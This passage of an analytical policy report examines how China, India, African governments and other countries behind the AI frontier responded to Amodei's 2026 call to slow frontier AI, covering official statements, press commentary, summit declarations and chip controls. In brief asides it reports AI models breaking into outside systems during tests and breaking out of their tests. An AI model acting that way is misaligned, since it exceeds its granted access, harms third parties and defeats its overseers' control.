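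Bauschard's second objection is weaker than it looks, because Amodei presents the two outcomes as alternatives: China either loses control of its systems or keeps control and uses them. The first is harder to answer. A reader in Beijing would also notice that Amodei gives no comparable account of what other countries should fear from an American lead.

### Who supported the plan

Musk wrote within hours that "Dario is right," and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the head of Google DeepMind had also agreed by that evening, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days before. Lagging states should not treat these agreements as independent confirmations, since the companies whose leaders agreed might all gain from rules that suit firms already at the frontier. According to Global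 Times, Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which Musk runs, about $1.25 billion a month under one of its deals for computing power.

Altman's support is more surprising because, according to the Fudan analysis, he had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to talking up a risk before selling the solution. Either the events of the summer persuaded him or his company's interests had changed, but his public statements don't show which.

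On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which deals mainly with legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its proposals, which include required risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A domestic speed limit would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the accusation were true. But Amodei still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and says little about international coordination. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious.

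### The official Chinese answer

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development.

Guo could have meant fear of AI or fear of China. Global Times reported on 18 September that he had been asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, which suggests that Guo meant fear of China. But Qi's article, which the newspaper had published two days earlier, presented Guo's words as a response to the "slow down" narrative. Someone who read only Qi would conclude that Beijing had dismissed the warnings about AI. In his reported words, Guo neither denied that AI is dangerous nor said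 whether companies should slow down.

The Commerce Ministry was blunter in responding to the US government. In early September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. ABC News reports that the ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry. That is an accusation of lock-in, but it concerns a dispute over copying, not warnings of catastrophe.

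According to the same news report, the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for the country to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. This makes it hard to argue that the Chinese state regards AI danger as an American invention, but it is not agreement with Amodei, because a security chief's idea of AI risk may include leaks and political dissent as well as loss of control. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI among countries of the Global South, and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt.

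### The scholars and the newspapers

Global Times ran at least five pieces on the subject between 13 and 18 September. The first, an editorial, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as a rational statement about safety (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). For the others, reporters interviewed scholars and industry analysts, whose views differ more than the headlines suggest.

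| Speaker | Standing | Main objection | On the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin Qiang | Fudan University | Governance must not lock in an advantage | Accepts it |
| Liu Shaoshan | AI institute in Shenzhen | Companies exaggerate for profit | Accepts the long-term risks |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua University | Amodei is protecting his company | Not addressed |
| Xiang Ligang | Technology commentator | The plan contradicts itself | Not addressed |
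| Liang Huaixin | University of International Business and Economics | The remedy preserves American dominance | Not addressed |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | Talk of runaway AI is a cover for capital | Comes closest to denying it |
| Fudan analysts | University research centre | The pause is unworkable and suits Anthropic | Doubt that it is near |
| Gao Wen | National advisory committee | Development comes first | Wants AI to be trustworthy |

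Nobody in the table says outright that the danger is invented and that the Americans know it. Li comes closest, telling Qi that technology companies cite runaway AI, but that the slowdown is really a story capital uses to protect its interests and a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming lead. This is still a claim about executives' motives, and they could have a bad motive for warning about a real danger.

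Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, makes a more careful version of this argument in the People's Daily article. He argues that AI companies have strong short-term incentives to make their technology look more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Politicians and investors see a company whose product might decide the future of civilisation as "strategic infrastructure", which gives it political weight, raises barriers to entry and lifts its valuation. Liu adds that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, so a country behind in AI still has to work out how much the warnings are exaggerated.

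Xiao thinks Amodei wants tighter restrictions to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which are challenging it on cost, performance and their following among developers worldwide. This is a stronger claim than saying that Amodei is sincere and happens to benefit. It explains the proposals on distillation and chips better than it explains the proposal to let outside evaluators into Anthropic's own offices.

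Xiang's complaint does not depend on claims about motive. Amodei admits that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, but in the same essay he proposes cutting China off from chips, computing power and models. American scholars see the same obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, although he also wants Washington to be ready to use threats to secure a mutual deal.

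Xin's remarks to Chen fit the accusation least well. He warns against using governance to lock in existing advantages, but his main worry is that Americans are so afraid of being overtaken that they are neglecting safety, regulation and long-term risks. The usual accusation is that they talk about the danger too much because of China. Chen's article also recounts evidence that supports the American warnings without disputing it, which suggests that the newspaper did not want its readers to think the danger imaginary. The article reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during tests, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyber capability.

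The Fudan analysis is the longest of the replies, and much of it is about whether a pause could work. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Models would go through several generations while governments negotiated. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement. The analysts add that American companies are putting their models on classified military networks, which other countries cannot inspect. These objections would be serious even if Anthropic's motives were perfect, and they apply to both China and the United States, since neither could verify that the other had paused.

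The analysts are less even-handed about Anthropic's motives. They report that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 1 June, three days before the report came out. They also describe its quarrel with the US Department of Defense, which wanted it to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company said that a further government restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The analysts treat the refusal as part of the company's branding, despite the expense. But if they take both profitable and costly acts as proof of a selfish motive, nothing the company does could clear it. They can fairly reply that the two bans mostly protect Americans. The quarrel was also about military uses, so a foreign reader can learn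 little from it about whether Anthropic believes its warnings of catastrophe.

Global Times similarly argued that if Anthropic believed the frontier should slow down, it would slow down itself, but it has instead signed deals for computing power that include more than $100 billion for Amazon over ten years. Anthropic had said in June that stopping alone would achieve little. A company with that view would keep building until others agreed to stop, and so would an insincere one, so the purchases are weak evidence of bad faith. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, made a prediction that is easier to test, telling Qi that no company will actually slow down.

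### Washington said no

In September 2026, the warnings came from AI companies and their researchers, while President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a slowdown. Trump dismissed the warnings the day after Amodei's essay, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson said that a moratorium would take away the country's competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but also to stay ahead of China. A government that wanted to use warnings of catastrophe to hold back its rivals would presumably have welcomed the essay.

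This counts against any version of the accusation in which the American state is behind the alarm. The Chinese reply is that American officials and companies want the same thing. Ma told Qi that officials openly defend American dominance, while the companies talk about slowing down to put pressure on China and stop the gap from closing. Zhou Mi, of a research academy on international trade, saw the same zero-sum thinking in both, with Americans assuming that others would treat them the way they would treat others.

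They are right that Amodei and Trump both want America in front, and Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. But Amodei and Trump would treat China differently. Trump rejects a slowdown and so does not ask China to hold back, whatever his government does about chips, whereas Amodei would try to bring China under limits. Their shared wish to stay ahead also does not show that the warnings are a tactic, because a person can want to lead in AI and sincerely think it is dangerous.

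Some Americans think a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) argues this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and sides with Trump. Chinese critics charge instead that a slowdown would trap China behind the United States. A single rule could not have both effects, but the two sides may be imagining different rules. A slowdown that binds only American companies could plausibly give China the lead, while one that comes with chip controls could plausibly keep it behind. Amodei's plan contains elements of both, which may be why it alarmed people in both Washington and Beijing.

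### The same accusation from Americans

David Sacks, the former White House official in charge of AI, told supporters of the September plan to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic". He called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. He had argued similarly in June that Anthropic was comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that it wanted the government to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the competition or to slow its rivals while it regrouped.

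The suspicion is therefore not limited to people from lagging states, but several of the Americans who voice it have interests of their own. Altman made the charge as Anthropic's main competitor and has since endorsed its plan, and Palihapitiya invests in technology companies. The pattern suggests that people accuse a warner of self-interest when the proposed rules might hurt them, whichever country they live in. Sacks sees American start-ups and open-source developers as the victims, while the Chinese critics see the victims as China and its companies. Sacks served an administration that is determined to keep the American lead, so he can hardly share the Chinese objection to the lead itself.

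Dave Karpf seems to have less at stake and makes a more modest case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine. But Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is about to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, which is compatible with slowing down. A lagging state could accept all of this and ask for the same thing internationally, with someone other than the leading company setting the pace.

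Chinese writers often cite these American critics. The Fudan analysts cite Sacks, Mueller and Altman, Global Times quotes Sacks, and the People's Daily article quotes Palihapitiya and passages from *The Atlantic* on sceptics who see the warnings as a marketing pitch. Quoting Americans is a good tactic because it makes the charge look less partisan. Some of the Chinese writers may also have come to believe the charge this way, since anyone who follows the American debate will find people close to the industry calling one another insincere.

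### What the statements reveal about belief

The number of Chinese articles is a poor guide to how widely people in China hold the suspicion. Global Times published most of those described here and chose whom to interview. Ma appears in two of them, and Guo's sentence appears in three. These five articles share an owner, an editorial line and some of their speakers, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

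The statements are better evidence of what China would object to in a negotiation. Officials and scholars complained about chips, access to models, the stated aim of widening the American lead, and rules that others would write, but rarely about outside evaluators or slowing down as such. Making China properly scared of AI, which Smith argues is necessary, would not remove any of those complaints, and several of the people who raise them say they already take the danger seriously.

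On the whole, the speakers tell their own public the same thing they tell foreigners. The Fudan analysis first appeared on the Chinese platform WeChat, and Hu Xijin and writers at Huxiu and Guancha made similar arguments in Chinese. The argument is therefore not meant only for foreigners, though it may be meant to please patriotic readers at home.

A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is better evidence because he was not speaking for the state. He wrote it on 13 September and it went viral. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions, and he doesn't trust Anthropic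 or OpenAI to prevent it. He breaks off one passage for fear of the censors, which he would not need to do if he were repeating the official position.

Liu's distrust looks sincere, and he does not play down what AI will be able to do. He also admits that he helps build the technology he worries about because other companies would carry on without him. Anthropic said something similar in June about pausing alone. His job may still have shaped his opinion, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and gives away models of the kind he wants everyone to have. He is one engineer, so his post cannot show what ministers in Beijing think.

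Official statements that accept the danger call for as much caution as those that express suspicion. A government that offers to lead the world in governing AI has to say that AI poses risks that need governing, so China's call for a system to manage those risks could also be a bargaining position. Beijing would give up nothing until the system began to restrict Chinese companies.

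## Public statements: India, Africa, Europe and other countries behind the frontier

Chinese officials often speak on behalf of the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some commentators in those countries partly share the suspicion, found in the Chinese press, that warnings of catastrophe protect the leaders in AI. Their governments mostly complain about other things, and several have endorsed a warning of catastrophe themselves.

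One of the closest versions of the accusation appeared in an Indian newspaper, The Pioneer, two days after Amodei's essay. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wrote that a pause "cannot become a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". MK still wants a temporary pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies, agreed levels of capability that trigger more testing or a halt, and a fixed review date. MK also wants India to press for wider access to AI and computing power, because otherwise a pause would freeze the present hierarchy. MK is sceptical about predictions of human extinction, but thinks governments should act on failures that have already happened, such as models breaking out of their tests.

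Another Indian commentator took a similar view of an earlier open letter that called for a pause. In The South First's *ChatGPT and the pause before the storm*, the writer doubts that the signers were as altruistic as they claimed, but still calls a pause sensible.

In Kenya, a columnist for The Star accused the United States in June 2026 of using export controls and technology restrictions to preserve its "strategic dominance" while citing national security. The columnist was accusing a leading country of holding others back, but the complaint was about computer chips, not warnings of catastrophe. None of the official statements discussed below claims that such warnings protect the leaders. A minister somewhere may well have said so, but it does not appear to be a common government position outside China.

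### Complaints that sound alike

People in countries behind in AI make at least four complaints about the warnings: that they are a pretext for holding others back, that they crowd out more pressing matters, that caution is a luxury for rich countries, and that the leading countries make the rules without everyone else. Only the first is strictly an accusation of ladder-kicking, which means that those ahead use the warnings to stop others from catching up.

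On 19 June 2026, India's ambassador to the United Nations told the leaders of the UN's new scientific panel on AI that the risks deserve "careful and rigorous examination" but "should not become the sole focus" of the panel's work (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The ambassador wanted equal attention for what AI could do for schools, hospitals and farms in developing countries. Others worry that harms already happening get too little attention. According to eTrade for all, an initiative led by the UN's trade body, panellists in Geneva pointed to unsafe AI companions and discriminatory decisions, which the law does not yet deal with adequately. These complaints are reasonable whatever the motives of those who warn of catastrophe, and a broader agenda would answer them.

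In a March 2024 article on India, Rajagopalan (2024) made the luxury complaint, writing that people in wealthy countries tend to discuss the dangers of machine learning, while the bigger question in India is human learning. India's population is young and may not peak until 2065, and its main economic task is to educate those people. After Amodei's September plan, analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly described wider use of AI, and managing the consequences, as a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown.

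This comes closer to ladder-kicking, since rich countries already have the growth that poorer ones are still seeking. But someone can say that caution is easier for rich countries without accusing them of wanting to keep others poor. The complaint is stronger against some kinds of caution than others. A rule that delayed a crop-advice service would hurt Indian farmers directly. A limit on training the largest models would mostly bind companies in the United States and China, and Indian hospitals could go on using existing models. India would still lose the better and cheaper models that might have followed, but this would be a smaller loss.

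Governments complain most often about being excluded. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank set up by developing countries, demanded in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies not decide the rules alone. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Brazil argued that only the UN could provide an inclusive and development-oriented system, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that even well-meaning discussions are too concentrated in Geneva. Exclusion can lock in the leading countries' advantage if they write rules that suit themselves. But they may also leave others out through haste or habit, and giving those others a real say over the rules would settle the complaint whatever the leaders' motives.

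Politicians often mix these complaints. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi came close to combining them into the accusation in a speech on 19 February 2026 (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He contrasted people who talk only about AI's dangers with people who see it as an opportunity, and placed India in the second group. He also objected that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" to be developed in secret. Modi did not connect the two remarks, though a listener could conclude from them that the fearful are protecting their asset. In the same speech, he compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy as well as help, and asked people to keep control of AI themselves.

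Modi also had a practical reason to be cheerful. Three Indian companies launched AI models or apps during the summit, and his speech ended with an invitation to design and develop AI in India. A host who wants investment has reason to play down danger, just as a company that sells safety has reason to play it up. Modi also argued that shared code is safer because millions of young people can improve it, which is a convenient argument for a country that depends on other people's models.

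### The fear of being cut off

That dependence became a public issue in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes the debate that followed in India, where some people proposed a national fund of $5 billion a year and others wanted to rely on open-source models. At the February summit, India had reported 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, in service and another 24,000 to come.

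The Indian government sought an assurance from Washington. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, reports that India said it had received a pledge of continued access. The pledge gives India little security, since Washington loses nothing by making it and might break it in a crisis. But India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains, which suggests that its government sees the United States more as a supplier to be managed than as a rival trying to hold it down.

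Better evidence of danger would not remove the fear of losing access to American models, and might make it worse, because the more dangerous a model looks, the more reason the American government has to withhold it from foreigners. A country that wants to build its own AI because of this fear may still take the warnings seriously.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first of a series of international summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments of Brazil, France, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all behind the frontier, endorsed its declaration, though they gave up nothing by endorsing it. According to the UK government, they agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that substantial risks might come from misuse or from unintended problems of control.

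Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) describes it as confirming a shared understanding of both opportunities and risks. AI developers also promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks, according to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026).

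France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. The final statement was signed by 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union (Business Standard, 2025). The United States and Britain did not sign it. According to *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), participants stressed inequality and support for developing countries, and discussion of AI risks was sidelined.

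A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven subjects, from skills and energy efficiency to the use of AI in science. On one of them, secure and trusted AI, the participants recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. The declaration does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that dozens of governments endorsed it immediately, without concrete commitments. The ministry's list of endorsers has 90 countries, including Brazil, France, Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are also on it, but Nigeria and South Africa are not.

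Companies' promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul they had promised frameworks for severe risks. In New Delhi they agreed to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They also agreed to test how well their systems work in different languages, particularly in the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

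India signed a declaration containing the word "catastrophic" in 2023 and chaired a summit that left it out in 2026. AI had become more capable in the meantime, so a smaller danger can hardly explain the change. It probably reflects the hosts' aims, since Britain had built a summit around safety, while France and India wanted to attract business and speak for a wider group of countries. India's example suggests that governments sign roughly what the host proposes, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe, whether or not the text mentions catastrophe. The American signature is more informative, because Washington would have had little reason to endorse a declaration that drops warnings of catastrophe if it were using them to restrain poorer countries.

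BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position. Its leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 (BRICS, 2025). In May 2026, their foreign ministers presented cooperation on AI mainly as a way to improve access for the Global South (ATNews, *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs Adopt Joint Statement*). *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders recognised the "immense opportunities" AI offers for growth at their summit on 12 September. MK criticised them for offering no restraint on frontier development. The leaders could hardly have answered Amodei's essay, which appeared the same day, but they had known about the Hugging Face incident since July.

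### Geneva, July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The General Assembly created the meeting to give every government an equal seat, so it was an obvious place for countries behind in AI to complain about the countries leading it.

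The UN itself warned of danger. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026) describes the question for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI as whether the technology could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. The UN secretary-general said that an experiment was being run on societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (ITU, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel had warned a week earlier that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Because the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve independently of governments and companies, a lagging state that distrusts American executives has much less reason to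 doubt the panel.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and for China. In G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation called AI first and foremost a development issue and argued that governance cannot succeed if only those with the greatest technological capabilities shape it. It asked for technology transfer, money, fair access to data and help building institutions. It accepted the need for safety and human oversight, provided that poorer countries got support to put them into practice.

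The delegation also said the panel's report confirmed its concerns about how few countries hold the computing power, data and skills. It did not mention the warning about safeguards. Motivated belief could explain the omission, but so could a short speaking slot and a long list of requests.

With these demands, the group bargained openly for what it wanted and did not claim that anyone had invented or exaggerated a danger to hold it back. The United States is not a member, so the group did not have to soften the text to satisfy Washington. The absence of this accusation is therefore decent evidence that developing countries do not hold it as a common position. Individual governments may still believe it, since more than 130 of them had to accept the wording.

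India's minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the meeting on 7 July that AI governance must preserve human oversight and prevent misuse, and that the Global South could take part properly only after closing "glaring capacity gaps" (The Tribune, *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*). The European Commission's Roberto Viola welcomed the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

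The meeting's chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of growing agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates broadly agreed that AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, and that unequal access to computing power and skills needs investment. They also broadly agreed that human rights, and children especially, need protection and that no country can govern AI alone, but the four areas did not include loss of control.

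The United Arab Emirates and France had co-chaired an earlier round of talks in Geneva on 10 July 2025. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) summarised the talks under the heading of inclusive, trusted and innovative governance in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*. The agenda included frontier risks and safety measures as well as skills and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*.

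All the countries below endorsed the "catastrophic harm" wording in 2023. For Kenya and Nigeria, the later statement is the one the Group of 77 made on behalf of its members.

| Country | Later official statement | Main concern in it |
|---|---|---|
| India | Ambassador to the UN, 19 June 2026 | Risks should not crowd out benefits |
| Brazil | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | The UN should be the place for governance |
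| Kenya | Group of 77, July 2026 | Exclusion and lack of capacity |
| Nigeria | Group of 77, July 2026 | Exclusion and lack of capacity |
| United Arab Emirates | Co-chair in Geneva, July 2025 | Inclusive and trusted governance |
| France | Co-chair in Paris, February 2025 | Inequality and support for poorer countries |

### Reasons for poorer countries to worry more

Contrary to the luxury complaint, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries have more to fear from advanced AI because they are less able to absorb its effects. They mean AI that matches or exceeds people at economically valuable tasks, which they thought likely within five to ten years.

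The concerns begin with jobs. Many developing countries have grown by selling cheap labour abroad, in factories and in services such as telemarketing and computer support. If AI does the service work for less, companies in rich countries can bring it home and automate it. Robots could later let them do the same with manual work. Poor countries would then lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that build the models.

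Advanced AI could also make armed conflict more destructive, and Africa, Asia and the Middle East already have the most armed conflict. It could help repressive governments stay in power, manipulate people on a new scale, and further marginalize smaller cultures. Nobody has a foolproof way to make the most advanced systems act in line with human values, and a failure could kill many people, possibly everyone.

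Myanmar illustrates how a new technology can overwhelm weak institutions. Internet access there rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but social media also spread hate speech and disinformation that worsened ethnic violence.

Only the last of the six reasons is about AI escaping human control. The others depend on who owns AI and how people use it, and some of them could support a demand for faster access. But the argument about jobs complicates the accusation that warnings protect the leaders. If advanced AI would destroy the work that poor countries sell, a slowdown at the frontier would give them more time to adapt, so the same limit that China sees as holding it back might protect a country that depends on cheap labour.

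Ireri and her colleagues start from the narrower problem that developers mostly design their safety tests for Western conditions, but companies and governments then use the systems in places where those conditions do not hold. Suppose a company tests a system for managing electricity in a country where hospitals have reliable backup power. A utility then installs it in a country where the same fragile grid powers hospitals, water pumps and the mobile network. A fault that caused an inconvenience in the test could kill people there. Ireri and her colleagues call for tests that account for such differences.

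OpenAI and Anthropic both define severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues also use thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but set the economic threshold at 5% of a country's GDP. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, that is $5 billion, a loss that could be a national disaster but is far below the American companies' threshold.

A harm also counts as a severe AI risk, rather than ordinary misfortune, only if AI is necessary to magnify an existing danger and the harm arrives too quickly for people and institutions to cope in the usual ways. Ireri and colleagues suggest methods that researchers can use with little money and poor internet connections, such as structured expert interviews and scenario planning.

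They think unfamiliar conditions in Africa are more likely to expose failures that could occur anywhere, because a system may behave well only in situations resembling its training. They do not expect Africa to produce its own kinds of misaligned AI. If so, tests in Africa would help everyone. The tests would also mainly burden the companies that build frontier systems, whereas the Chinese critics expect safety testing to burden those who come later.

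Neither paper is fully independent confirmation that the danger is real, because Abungu and colleagues rely on predictions by experts who mostly work in rich countries, and Ireri and colleagues draw on the American companies' own safety frameworks. The papers are better evidence that people outside the frontier state can have local reasons to take the danger seriously, and suspicion of American motives does not address those reasons.

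### China's organisation and the suspicion of China

In July 2026, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Citing Chinese state media, Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that the organization will be based in Shanghai and promote the global governance of AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica.

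China is also offering practical help, though not much so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, or fewer than eight a year per country if spread evenly over 130 countries. The free Chinese models are probably far more useful to them, because anyone can use them without permission from Beijing or Washington.

Critics of the United States often spare China. The Kenyan columnist does not mention Chinese ambitions, and praises emerging economies that offer "development centred partnerships". MK, however, names Chinese companies alongside American ones as possible beneficiaries of a pause. Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the Global South and group it with the rich countries, because they say it builds advanced models and will take most of the gains. The science academies of the BRICS countries, China's partners, complain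 that AI capability is "concentrated in a few countries and firms", but do not name any (BRICS Science Academies Forum, 2026).

One fair reason for the difference is that China does not lead in AI and has not asked poorer countries to stop developing it. China gives away strong models, while the United States restricts chip exports and has withdrawn a model from foreign users. The charge of kicking away the ladder therefore fits American policy better, at least for now. But the fear of dependence or exclusion should apply to both countries, since an organisation based in Shanghai could also write rules that suit China. Poorer states that say nothing about this may trust China, or they may want its help and not want to offend it.

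A country can join China's organisation to get training and cheap technology without trusting Beijing, and one that stays out may only be waiting to see what the organisation does. Countries' reactions would reveal more than membership does if Chinese companies reached the frontier and stopped releasing their best models. A poorer country that objected to American restrictions on principle should then object to China's as well.

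### Who speaks for a country

Officials have the clearest authority to speak for their countries, but their statements alone would understate the concern about safety among other people who follow AI. Organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first.

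The ITU gives these results by type of contributor, not by country. If rich countries accounted for a larger share of the companies and charities than of the governments, part of the apparent gap between governments and everyone else would be a gap between rich and poor countries.

Joint texts also hide disagreement, because they tend to leave out criticism of the countries that endorse them. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it could not have accused either of holding other countries back. The Group of 77 was freer to criticise Washington, but it was speaking jointly with China and was unlikely to criticise Beijing.

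Scholars and columnists can speak more frankly than elected officials, but they don't represent voters. Several of the researchers who want poorer countries to worry about catastrophe work partly in Western institutions. Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge, Iradukunda studied law at Harvard, and the Canadian government has supported the think tank that published their paper. One contributor to the African proposal on safety tests received British and Canadian government funding. A critic could say these researchers indirectly represent American or European views, but would then have to apply the same standard to a minister who wants American chips or places on Chinese training programmes. Funding may affect which questions people ask, but it is not evidence of whether a Kenyan electricity grid would survive a fault that tests in California had missed.

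## Conduct: what frontier and lagging states do about the danger

The United States began blocking sales of its best AI chips to China in 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit put catastrophe on governments' agenda. Washington has since loosened and retightened these controls, citing national security each time. Warnings of catastrophe therefore have little to do with the policy that probably does most to hold China back.

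### Chips

American firms such as Nvidia design the best AI chips. Under the 2022 US rules, an exporter needed a licence to send a high-end AI chip to China and was unlikely to get one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), justified the change on national security and foreign policy grounds, including the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

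BIS requires applicants to show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States has checked the chip's performance and security. None of these conditions concerns what the buyer's AI models can do or whether the buyer tests them for danger. A government that mainly feared catastrophe might have reserved the chips for companies that ran such tests.

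A tighter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The earlier rules covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because American officials fear the chips will end up in China. In those five countries, the rule largely exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said it wanted to stop companies getting round existing restrictions and that the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology.

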